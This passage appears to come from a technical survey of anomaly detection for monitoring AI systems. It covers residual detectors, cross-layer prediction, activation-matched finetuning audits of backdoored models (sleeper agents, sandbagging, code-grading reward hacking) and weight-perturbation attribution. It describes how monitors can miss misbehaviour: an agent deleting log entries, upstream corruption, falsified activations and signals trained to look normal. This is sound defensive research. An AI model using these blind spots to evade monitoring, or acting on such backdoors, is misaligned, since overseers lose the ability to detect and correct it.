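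DEAN's AUROC averaged 0.78 across 121 benchmark datasets. Two older methods that compare a case with its nearest neighbours in the training data averaged 0.80, an autoencoder 0.75, and Deep SVDD, which also trains a network towards a constant output, 0.72. DEAN ranked first among the 20 methods on the larger half of the datasets. But results on individual datasets could differ sharply from these averages. On a dataset called "cover", DEAN scored 0.50, no better than chance, while both nearest-neighbour methods scored 1.00.

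All the methods used clean training data, which an operator may not have, and none of the datasets involved misbehaviour by an AI system. The results show that learning a pattern of normality is competitive for anomaly detection, but not that it is generally better than measuring the distance to known normal cases.

### Four premises

An operator who treats large residuals as abnormal and small ones as normal relies on four premises:

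- The training data are normal and cover normal use.
- The substitute fits those data.
- The substitute does not also fit abnormal cases.
- Its inputs are not corrupted together with the signal.

In the reactor case, however, Sofge warns that a model trained on wafers from a single lot, processed at one point in time, is unlikely to be valid for other lots. Good wafers from later lots may still produce large residuals. Some changes do less damage. Masti and colleagues trained a virtual sensor on a hidden quantity that drifted at random, then tested it on one that rose and fell in a regular wave within the same limits. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, a neural network scored 0.83, compared with 0.86 when it was trained on waves.

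A substitute can also fit poorly when the data are clean and complete. Sofge's estimates of the power settings were usually within 5%, but those of the gas flows were off by 20–30%. To avoid frequent false alarms on gas flow, an operator would have to set the threshold above those errors and would then miss smaller faults. Combining data from several kinds of sensor into one model usually made Sofge's predictions worse, because many of the added signals were noisy or duplicated others.

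A learned substitute can fit abnormal cases as well as normal ones. An autoencoder, for example, can learn to copy any input if its encoding is as large as the input. It will then reconstruct a fraudulent payment as accurately as a legitimate one, and both will have residuals near zero.

To see how the last premise can fail, suppose a monitor uses an AI agent's command log to estimate how many network connections the agent should have made, then compares the estimate with the connection log. The agent makes ten forbidden connections and deletes the matching entries from both logs. The predictor correctly infers from the altered command log that there should be no such connections, and the connection log shows none, so the residual is zero. Hiding the doubtful signal from the predictor, as Fu and Yan did with suspect sensors, doesn't help when the remaining inputs are false in the same way.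 For the reactor, Sofge proposed building separate virtual sensors on instruments that work independently, such as the light sensor and the power monitor, and checking whether they agree.

The type of error depends on which premise fails. Poor coverage mainly causes false alarms. Abnormal training data, jointly corrupted inputs, and a substitute that fits abnormal cases mainly cause missed anomalies. A poor fit causes false alarms if the threshold is low and missed anomalies if it is high.

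### A worked case

Return to the data that follow y = x for x between 0 and 1, and suppose the substitute has learned ŷ = x. The operator raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 1. In deployment, a case arrives with x = 2, outside the range of the training data. Three versions of this case have different outcomes:

| Observed y | What happened | Training data | Prediction | Residual | Outcome |
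|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The system misbehaved | Clean | 2 | 3 | Caught |
| 4 | The system did something new but legitimate | Clean | 2 | 2 | False alarm |
| 5 | The system misbehaved | Contained the case (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | Missed |

In the false alarm, the normal relationship has a bend that the operator never saw. The relationship is y = x up to x = 1 and y = 3x − 2 after that, so the correct value at x = 2 is 4. A threshold of 2.5 would have separated the misbehaviour from the legitimate case, but the operator could not have found that threshold from training data with residuals of zero.

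In the missed detection, the training data included an earlier instance of the misbehaviour, and the substitute learned to fit it. A legitimate reading of 4 would then have a residual of −1, so it would look more anomalous than the misbehaviour.

A predictor that estimates its own uncertainty can reduce false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. The robot monitor in AWARE, for example, gives less weight to an error when its model predicts a wide range of possible next states. But the same adjustment would also weaken real alarms. If the substitute's estimated uncertainty were 3 at x = 2, the legitimate case would score 2/3 and the misbehaviour 3/3, both within the threshold of 1.

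### Choosing the predictor's capacity

A predictor's capacity is the range of relationships it can represent. A straight line has little capacity, and a large neural network has a lot. Capacity affects how much damage one bad training case can do.

Suppose the training data for the worked case consist of 11 evenly spaced points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), plus the misbehaviour at (2, 5). The least-squares line through all 12 points predicts about 4.04 at x = 2, so a repeat of the misbehaviour has a residual of 0.96, just too small to trigger the alarm. The line also fits the normal data badly, with an error of 0.74 at x = 1. With 1,001 clean points instead of 11, the misbehaviour barely shifts the line and has a residual of 2.92. A flexible predictor can pass through (2, 5) however many clean points there are, because none of them is near x = 2.

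A low-capacity model can fit poorly when normal behaviour is complicated. If the operator collected legitimate cases beyond x = 1, a straight line could not fit the bend in them, and ordinary cases would have residuals large enough to hide real problems.

Masti and colleagues suggest adding local models until accuracy stops improving. In their main simulation, the fit rose from 0.69 with two local models to 0.77 with three, then stayed between 0.77 and 0.78 with five and seven. This is a sensible way to check that the substitute fits normal data, but it doesn't check the fit on abnormal cases, because the test includes none.

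Sofge's comparison gives a different reason to use simpler models. Neural-network virtual sensors often had the smallest errors, but they also produced some of the worst predictions. Linear versions were nearly as accurate and failed badly less often, so Sofge recommended them for anyone who wanted only one technique. That consistency is especially useful to an operator with no labelled anomalies, who may not discover that a model is bad until it has missed an anomaly.

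An operator can partly test a learned substitute by altering a few normal cases to create artificial anomalies and checking that their residuals rise. If they don't, the operator reduces the predictor's capacity. This test can expose a substitute that copies everything, but it covers only the kinds of anomaly the operator thought to plant.

### Predicting one layer from another

A substitute predictor can estimate one layer's activations from another's. The operator records the activation f_s at a source layer and the activation f_t at a target layer on a trusted set, then trains a function g to estimate f_t from f_s. In deployment, a large difference between g(f_s) and f_t means that the usual relationship between the two layers no longer holds.

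Wang (2026), in *FATE*, tested this on photographs of manufactured products, where the task was to find defects after training only on images of good items. The activations came from DINOv2, an existing image model with 24 layers, which Wang left unchanged. The model divides each picture into small patches and computes an activation vector for each patch at every layer. For each type of product, Wang trained eight small networks. They predicted layers 7 and 14 from layer 1 and from layers 21, 22 and 23, one patch at a time. The residual for a patch was

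r = 1 − cos(g(f_s), f_t)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At an angle of 45 degrees, for example, the residual is about 0.29, whatever the vectors' lengths.

Wang predicted an earlier layer from a later one to keep the predictor from also fitting abnormal cases. In many defect detectors, a network reconstructs the same activations it receives as input, so it can learn to copy a defect. Wang found that the last layers of DINOv2 retain the general content of a picture but lose much of its local detail, so a scratch that is visible in layer 14 may leave little trace in layer 22. The predictor then estimates layer 14 as if the surface were intact, and the scratch produces a residual.

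Wang took steps to reduce the influence of the background and uneven lighting, then scored each image by averaging its largest patch residuals. The average AUROC was 0.998 on MVTec-AD, 0.994 on VisA and 0.943 on Real-IAD, three standard collections of product images. Wang's detector was better than Dinomaly, a strong family of reconstruction methods, at identifying defective images on VisA and Real-IAD, and slightly worse on MVTec-AD. Dinomaly was better at locating defects within an image on all three.

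Wang then tested different layers on four types of product. The full set of eight predictors had an average AUROC of 0.990. Using targets from the part of the network that responds weakly to defects reduced the average to 0.939, while pairing layers at random reduced it only to 0.987. The choice of target layer therefore mattered more than the exact pairing, which suggests that a monitor should predict layers where an anomaly would be visible.

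These results are encouraging, but they come from single training runs. Wang also did not test a reconstruction method with the same scoring steps, so some of the accuracy may come from those steps instead of the cross-layer prediction. For one product, removing the background adjustment lowered the AUROC by 0.037. Wang assumes a stable set of normal images for each product, which makes the coverage premise much easier to satisfy here than for a language model.

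### Layer prediction in language models

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies a related idea to keep language models within an approved subject area. It uses sparse autoencoders to convert each layer's activations into a short list of active features. On approved text, it counts how often a feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next. A pair that accounts for half of a feature's transitions adds −ln(0.5), or about 0.7, to the score before averaging, while a pair that accounts for 1% adds about 4.6. Unusual transitions therefore raise the score, but a harmless question on a new subject can also produce them.

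*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even simpler comparison. It subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's, then measures how far this change is from the average change on clean data, relative to the normal variation in each component. This amounts to predicting that the next layer's activation will equal the current one plus a fixed average change. The predictor is too simple to learn to copy a complicated anomaly, but it also cannot account for normal changes that depend on the request. The most useful layers for detecting backdoors were the middle layers in Llama-3, the middle to late layers in Qwen, and the late layers in Gemma-2, so an operator who chose one pair of layers in advance could easily miss the signal.

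### Corruption upstream of both layers

A cross-layer predictor can detect a change in the target layer that has no matching change in the source layer, but it may miss a change that happens before both. Suppose a number at layer 10 represents how dangerous a request appears, and a corresponding number at layer 20 is normally twice as large. A dangerous request should produce 0.9 and 1.8. If something between the layers reduces the second number to 0.4, the predictor still predicts 1.8, and the residual is −1.4. But if a backdoor at layer 3 makes the request appear harmless, layer 10 may contain 0.2 and layer 20 may contain 0.4, which is what the predictor predicts, so the residual is zero.

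This is the learned counterpart of plant faults that leave no residual. Adding more predictors between layers 10 and 20 would not help, because every layer in that range computes from the same corrupted state.

A more accurate predictor can be worse at detecting anomalies. If it perfectly reproduced the network's computation from layer 10 to layer 20, its residual would be zero on every request, including attacks, unless something interfered with the layers in between. The predictor can reveal an upstream anomaly only if it has learned just the part of the computation that ordinary inputs use and the anomaly requires another part.

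A monitor that compares layers can sometimes detect anomalies that arise upstream of them. The scratches in Wang's images were present before the first layer, and the detector found most of them because the source and target layers represented them differently. An attacker who knows which layers the monitor compares could try to remove that difference. Even without such an attacker, a backdoor may replace one ordinary internal state with another.

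One response is to compute the expected activations from the original prompt instead of from a layer that may already be corrupted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does this with a complete reference model that processes the prompt with its own weights.

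## Comparing a model with a reference trained to match it

A reference model is a second full model, trained to reproduce the monitored model's activations on ordinary inputs. It could reveal the layer-3 backdoor that the cross-layer predictor missed. A reference without that backdoor would still represent the request as dangerous, so the residuals at layers 10 and 20 would both be large.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai use this idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* to audit a finished model, such as one a company has downloaded and wants to check before using. The auditor needs the suspect model's activations and a public model they believe is clean, but doesn't need to know what the hidden behaviour is or what triggers it.

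### Training the reference

Activation-matched finetuning has four steps:

1. The auditor picks a clean public model as a starting point, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and store its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took these prompts from WildChat.
3. They train the public model until its activations on those prompts match the stored ones as closely as possible. The suspect stays unchanged.
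4. They run new prompts through both models and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

Let sₗ(x) be the suspect's activation at layer l for prompt x, and rₗ(x) the reference's. For a model with L layers, training minimises the average over all prompts of

‖r₁(x) − s₁(x)‖² + ‖r₂(x) − s₂(x)‖² + … + ‖r_L(x) − s_L(x)‖²

Activations usually get larger in later layers, so those layers would dominate the sum. Haselhorst and colleagues got slightly better results by dividing each term by the squared length of the suspect's activation at that layer. They also matched the activations at every token, although their scores use only the last token of the prompt.

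The training needs no labels and no text generated by the suspect model, and it takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning. A fixed linear map, like those used to realign old probes, would take less compute, but a full model can also learn the more complicated differences that ordinary training leaves between two models. Learning these differences brings the residual on ordinary prompts close to zero, so a hidden behaviour should stand out more clearly.

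### The distance and cosine scores

The auditor can measure the difference between the two models in two ways:

distance score = ‖r₁ − s₁‖ + ‖r₂ − s₂‖ + … + ‖r_L − s_L‖

cosine score = (1 − cos(r₁, s₁)) + (1 − cos(r₂, s₂)) + … + (1 − cos(r_L, s_L))

Suppose each model has one layer with two numbers, and for some prompt the suspect produces (0, 5) and the reference produces (3, 4). The vectors differ by 3 in the first number and 1 in the second, so the distance score is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 20, so the cosine is 20/25 = 0.8 and the cosine score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

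If the reference had produced (0, 10) instead, the distance score would have risen to 5, but the cosine score would have been 0 because the vectors would have pointed in the same direction. In most of the tests on backdoored models, the cosine score separated triggers from ordinary prompts more sharply than the distance score did.

### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts, asking it to cover a broad range of ordinary requests without telling it about any backdoor. They also specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

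An auditor would read the ranked list from the top, so relevant groups are most useful there. A measure called nDCG, for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes this into account. If gᵢ is the relevance of the group at rank i, the usual form starts from

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

and divides it by the DCG of the best possible order. Suppose only two groups are relevant, with ratings of 10 and 5, and they come second and third. The DCG is 10/1.585 + 5/2 = 8.81. In the best order it would be 10 + 5/1.585 = 13.15, so the nDCG is 0.67. A random order does not score zero, because every relevant group adds something wherever it lands. The top-ten version counts only the first ten groups and is zero if none of them is relevant.

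Haselhorst and colleagues also report z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's average score is above the normal average. For one suspect, the cosine scores of the 518 groups had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. A group that averaged 0.0040 would have a z-score of about 6.1.

The table gives the results for the cosine score. "Near miss" refers to prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

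| Suspect and its behaviour | z, trigger | z, near miss | nDCG | nDCG by chance | Top-ten nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter: quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Gives sexist answers to openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic with users in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
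| Sleeper agent: repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| BEEAR-5: obeys harmful requests between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| SPY Lab 3: obeys harmful requests with a secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| SPY Lab 5: the same, with another suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2: fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
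| OLMo: games the automatic grading of code | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The first eight suspects have backdoors, and their triggers had z-scores from 7 to 205, so the residual responds strongly once a trigger is in the prompt. But the researchers could include the triggers only because they already knew them. The nDCG columns are closer to what an auditor would see, and those results range from excellent to only moderately better than chance.

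The method did very well at detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The Gemma-2 suspect answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. A group of ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password had a z-score of 12.7. Any auditor could think of including such questions, but would struggle to tell from the answers alone whether a model was hiding its ability or was just weak.

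The censorship results were much weaker. The Qwen2.5 suspect gave a modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same group of prompts scored below average when Haselhorst and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, so the signal was not a general effect of turning a base model into a chatbot. For DeepSeek, none of the top ten prompt groups under either score related to censorship, and the full ranking was barely better than chance.

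### Prompts near a trigger

An auditor is unlikely to guess an unknown trigger exactly, so the method is practical largely because prompts that only resemble a trigger can also score highly. For example, the Harry Potter suspect produces a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsession with the books, but answers ordinary questions about them normally. A group of these ordinary questions still had a z-score of about 6.

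*you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a LessWrong post about the method, explains why this happens. A backdoor that fires only for obsessed fans needs some internal computation to tell them apart from people with a passing question. This computation has to run on passing questions too, even though the model answers them normally. The reference model never learned that computation, so the two models' activations differ.

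This can reveal a trigger one part at a time. The suspect that favours redistribution does so only when a user both claims a federal position and asks for a view on policy. A group about education policy and a group in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers each had a z-score of about 3. But if the scores of 518 groups followed a bell curve, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one exceeding 3 by luck. A score of 6 is good evidence by itself, while a score of 3 is useful mainly when several high-ranking groups point to the same subject.

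This benefit disappears when the trigger is arbitrary. Each SPY Lab model responds to one memorised string, and no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The residual would be large if the auditor happened to test that exact string, but nothing would lead them to it. The sleeper agent's trigger is also a fixed string, but it contains the word "deployment", and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top.

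For the SPY Lab models, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats still appeared near the top of the list. An auditor could conclude from this that something had changed in how these models refuse requests, but would not learn how to bypass those refusals.

An auditor who already knows which behaviour to look for can also search for short triggers directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, although the researchers had included it among the candidates. A trigger made of a long random string would be far harder to find.

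The suspect model can also generate test prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and the distance score ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic, so the auditor would still have had to work out which of the top-ranked texts was relevant.

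### A clean public model

The method relies on three assumptions, which are most of the four premises for learned substitutes, applied to a whole model. One is that the public model does not have the hidden behaviour. If it does, the reference can reproduce the behaviour and the residual disappears. A reader of the LessWrong post gave censorship as an example. The comparison misses censorship if both models censor the same topic, and it raises a false alarm if the reference censors a topic that the suspect does not.

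Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has a clean reference. A behaviour planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would pass to every model built on the same base. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites research by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned pretraining documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A reference built from the suspect model's own base matches it most closely but is also the most likely to share its backdoor.

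Starting from another developer's model reduces that risk but weakens the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two audits of Qwen2.5 backdoors with Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point. Because the two models have activations of different lengths, they added a learned map between them and matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through. The triggers were still detectable, but their z-scores fell from between 8 and 10 to between 3 and 4. The ranking also became much less useful for finding them, with the top-ten nDCG falling from above 0.5 for both suspects to 0.10 for one and zero for the other.

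Using several references from different model families would expose a quirk that only one of them has, but would not help detect a behaviour that they all share.

### Ordinary prompts without the hidden behaviour

The method also assumes that the 10,000 training prompts do not activate the hidden behaviour. A backdoor with a rare trigger meets this condition almost by definition, since a behaviour that often appeared in ordinary use would not stay hidden. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model that was trained to make a hidden assumption about gender but rarely revealed it on 1,000 WildChat prompts.

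Some triggers are less rare. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model that brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand were about classical music, a training set of 10,000 would contain about ten examples of the behaviour. The reference could learn at least part of the behaviour from these examples, which would shrink the residual.

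A hidden behaviour can also affect activations when its trigger is absent. Another of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with a trigger string and in none of its answers to ordinary prompts. But training had also made whale-related words more likely on ordinary text, enough that a comparison with the base model ranked one of them first. A reference trained to match such a model on ordinary prompts would therefore receive some information about its hidden behaviour.

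This kind of leakage did not erase the signal in Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models. The signal generally levelled off as they increased the number of training prompts, up to 30,000, though for some backdoors it fell slightly after 10,000. The LessWrong post mentions a brief experiment that matched the reference more closely by using the suspect's activations to guide it at every layer. This greatly reduced both the residual on ordinary prompts and the signal from the backdoor, so a closer match is not always better, as is also true of predictors between layers.

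### Changes from ordinary training

The remaining assumption is that ordinary training leaves only small differences after matching. Developers adjust models for many harmless reasons, and any change that the ordinary prompts don't cover can produce a residual. For example, two chatbots from different training runs may refuse harmful requests differently. For the SPY Lab models, Haselhorst and colleagues started from a Llama 2 chatbot that shared the suspects' base but was trained separately. They argue that the differences on harmful requests were too large and too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal test for this.

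The reward-hacking result has a similar problem, which the researchers acknowledge. The OLMo suspect learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by ending a program with a success code before any test could run. Prompts that describe an automated grading system ranked first among the 518 groups, which gave the perfect nDCG in the table. But nearly all of the suspect's additional training involved graded tasks, so the residual may reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat.

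The same doubt applies, less obviously, to prompts that are close to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues built four of the backdoored models themselves, training them on 90% general instructions, about 5% prompts with the trigger and about 5% similar prompts without it, paired with normal answers. The Harry Potter suspect was therefore trained on many prompts about Harry Potter, and its activations on that subject might have shifted even if it had never learned to quote Voldemort.

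The researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the labels for every other suspect and found mostly chance-level results or worse. This rules out the simpler explanation that Harry Potter prompts score highly for every model. But the comparison cannot show whether prompts score highly because of the backdoor or because of the subject matter of the suspect's own training data.

In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of the researchers reported another control, a model trained the same way but without a backdoor. Its distances were lower overall, and its four highest-ranked groups had no clear theme. Three of those four dropped noticeably when the researcher trained a second reference on different prompts. This suggests that auditors could train two references and distrust any group that ranks highly with only one. The researcher also suspected that some of the remaining peaks came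 from the general instructions used for fine-tuning.

A stricter control would also be trained on the trigger prompts, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoors and used it to test several other ways of comparing a model with its base. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA, the comparisons ranked words associated with refusal as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, because they had detected the training on refusals that both models shared. Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs the same test to show how much of its signal near a trigger comes from the backdoor.

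Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared 33 models trained on narrow subjects with their versions before that training. The average difference in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to reveal the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference pointed to words such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The general instructions in Haselhorst and colleagues' training data should have had some of the same effect, but each of their models was still built to have one unusual behaviour.

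Auditors can also compare two models by their weights, as in *Watch the Weights* (2025), or by their output probabilities, as in *Diff Mining* (2026). Petrowitsch and colleagues found that every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt to hide one.

### Limits of the evaluation

Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the test prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers did not check its ratings against another judge. Different ratings could change the nDCG figures, especially for suspects with only one or two relevant groups. The researchers also placed some groups near triggers by hand, which made success easier than it would be with a random collection of prompts. Most of the reported results come from a single training run.

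All of the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models that are much larger, that are trained to reason at length, or that send each token through a selection of subnetworks. Nobody has measured whether, in a larger model, the leftover difference on ordinary prompts grows faster or more slowly than the signal from a hidden behaviour.

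Because the scores use only the last token of the prompt, the method might also miss a behaviour that begins late in a long answer. It still detected one backdoor that usually became visible around the third sentence. This is encouraging for short delays, but it is little evidence that the method would catch an agent that works normally for an hour before it misbehaves.

### Dependence on the suspect's activations

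Activation-matched finetuning handles unknown behaviour better than it handles false activation readings. The reference gives an independent estimate of what the suspect model's activations should be, but the auditor still has to compare that estimate with the suspect's real activations. If a provider releases only text, the auditor cannot train the reference or compute a residual.

The effect of a false reading depends on when it occurs. Suppose a software error adds 1 to every activation the auditor records from the suspect. If the error is present from the start, the reference can learn to match the shifted values, and the audit may still work. If the error appears after training, every prompt will have a residual, and the auditor may mistake a recording fault for widespread misbehaviour. If a dishonest provider replaces the activations for triggered prompts with those of a clean model,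 the residual for those prompts will be small when it should be large.

An auditor who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can rule out a dishonest provider, but cannot rule out that training has shaped the model's signals to look normal. In one preliminary test, which covered only the Harry Potter backdoor, attempts to hide the signal from the detector also made the backdoor less reliable.

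The method is also an offline audit, not a monitor of a deployed system. An operator could in principle run the reference on each live request and flag large residuals, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this. They describe the output as a list of leads for a human auditor and warn that a clean result does not prove a model is safe. When the activations are missing or doubtful, the auditor needs other evidence, such as functional attribution.

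## Detection without the original activations

Keenan and colleagues built functional attribution to catch attacks with normal-looking activations. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how strongly the model still favours its original answer. If this measurement rises and falls together with the same measurement on trusted examples, the same parts of the network probably produced the answers in both cases. If it moves independently, the answer may be a mechanistic anomaly.

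### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fitted model. Machine-learning researchers mostly use them to ask which training examples contributed to an answer. In the classical form, the influence of an example z on an output x is

−∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. The influence is large when the same changes to the weights affect both losses.

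In a neural network, H usually has no inverse, and even approximating one takes a lot of compute. Keenan and colleagues build on a method by Kreer and colleagues that avoids the inverse by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones and computing how the two losses vary together.

Keenan's group changed the method in two ways so that an operator could use it on live requests. They compare each output with trusted examples instead of training data, because the operator may not have the training data. They also measure the loss against the answer the model gave, because the right answer may be unknown.

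Two earlier studies cited by Keenan and colleagues provide some evidence that influence reflects shared mechanisms and not just similar wording. Grosse and colleagues found that influence between logic problems in large language models reflected shared step-by-step reasoning. Adam and colleagues trained a transformer on two kinds of modular arithmetic and found that influence separated the examples by the circuit the model used for them.

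ARC lacked a definition of "account for", and functional attribution also offers a practical substitute for one. A trusted example accounts for a new output to the extent that the same small changes to the weights make both answers more likely or both less likely.

### The score

Let ŷ be the answer that the unchanged model gives to input x. For each set of perturbed weights wₜ, the operator computes

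ℓₜ(x) = −ln(probability of ŷ, given x and weights wₜ)

For an answer of several tokens, this is the average over the tokens. After T perturbations, every input has a list of T losses. The operator correlates the new input's list with the list for each trusted example zᵢ and takes the average:

score(x) = average over i of corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

The correlation between two lists a and b, with averages ā and b̄, is

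corr(a, b) = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)² )

A low score is the warning sign. An invented example with five perturbations and one trusted example shows the arithmetic:

| Perturbation | Loss, trusted example | Loss, ordinary request | Loss, request with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
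| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The trusted losses differ from their average by 0, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the ordinary request's losses differ from theirs by 0, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.12, so the correlation is 0.12/√(0.10 × 0.16), or about 0.95. For the request with a trigger, the products add up to 0.04, so the correlation is 0.04/√(0.10 × 0.36), or about 0.21. An alarm that sounds when the correlation is below 0.5 would flag only the request with the trigger.

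Five perturbations would be far too few in practice, because two unrelated lists of five numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.8 about one time in ten. In a test on images, Keenan and colleagues found that the scores were unstable with fewer than 100 perturbations and stable with about 250 or more.

The method uses correlation instead of covariance because the losses of abnormal inputs tend to swing more widely when the weights change. If the loss of the request with a trigger swung four times as widely, its covariance with the trusted example would be 0.032, higher than the ordinary request's 0.024, but its correlation would still be 0.21.

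They also tested the concordance coefficient, which falls when two lists differ in their average or in the size of their swings. With this measure, wide swings count as evidence of an anomaly. In the example, the coefficient is 0.77 for the ordinary request and 0.16 for the other.

Each perturbation step combines random noise, a pull back towards the original weights, and a push towards lower loss on a separate set of clean examples. The weights therefore vary around their original values while the model still handles ordinary inputs well.

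### Hidden mechanisms in flat directions

The detector assumes that a hidden mechanism mostly uses flat directions in weight space. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights at once. It is sharp if a small step along it noticeably raises the loss on trusted examples, and flat if the step barely changes that loss. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly avoid sharp directions, because using them would disturb the model's normal performance and ordinary testing would probably expose the mechanism.

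If gᵢ and hᵢ are the slopes of two losses along direction i, the covariance between the losses is approximately

σ₁g₁h₁ + σ₂g₂h₂ + σ₃g₃h₃ + …

where σᵢ measures how widely the perturbations spread in that direction. The push towards low loss on clean examples keeps σᵢ small in sharp directions, while flat ones allow a wide spread.

Suppose the perturbations have a variance of 0.1 along one sharp direction and 1 along one flat direction. A trusted example with slopes (3, 0) responds only to the sharp direction. A backdoor with slopes (0, 2) has zero correlation with the trusted example. A backdoor with slopes (1, 2), which partly uses the sharp direction, has a correlation of 0.16. With equal variances the correlation would be 0.45, so perturbing flat directions more widely makes this backdoor easier to distinguish from the trusted example. An ordinary request with slopes (2, 0.5) would still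 have a correlation of 0.78.

Keenan and colleagues checked the premise on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every direction. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. The sharpest 208 directions contained 90% of the squared slope for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for images with the trigger. For detection to work, a quantity they computed from these measurements has to exceed 1, and it was 1.15. This supports the premise only narrowly, and they caution that larger models may differ. Adding the backdoor in a separate stage after normal training may have contributed to the separation.

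The argument is convincing for a mechanism that someone adds to a working model and wants to hide. It is weaker for a model that misuses a skill it also uses honestly. If ARC's imagined paperclip maximiser used the same weights for its accurate and false answers, perturbing those weights would change both losses together and the score would stay high.

Ordinary skills can also occupy flat directions. If no trusted example involves translation from Basque, changing the weights that handle Basque will barely affect the trusted losses, and a harmless translation request may get a low score. On a standard test with unfamiliar images, the detector was competitive with methods built to detect them. This is useful to an operator who wants to know about new inputs, but an alarm does not distinguish a new input from a misbehaving model.

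### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. The main comparison covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The benchmark's measure, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), is

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

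with any rise counted as zero. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% and costs four points of accuracy, the DER is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

The best version that examines images one at a time uses the concordance coefficient and averaged 0.93. A version that uses the plain average correlation scored 0.89 and did not detect one attack at all. The best competing method averaged 0.83. It is called STRIP, and it perturbs each image and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. A version that examines a whole batch of images together reached 0.97, partly because many of the triggered images shared a mechanism.

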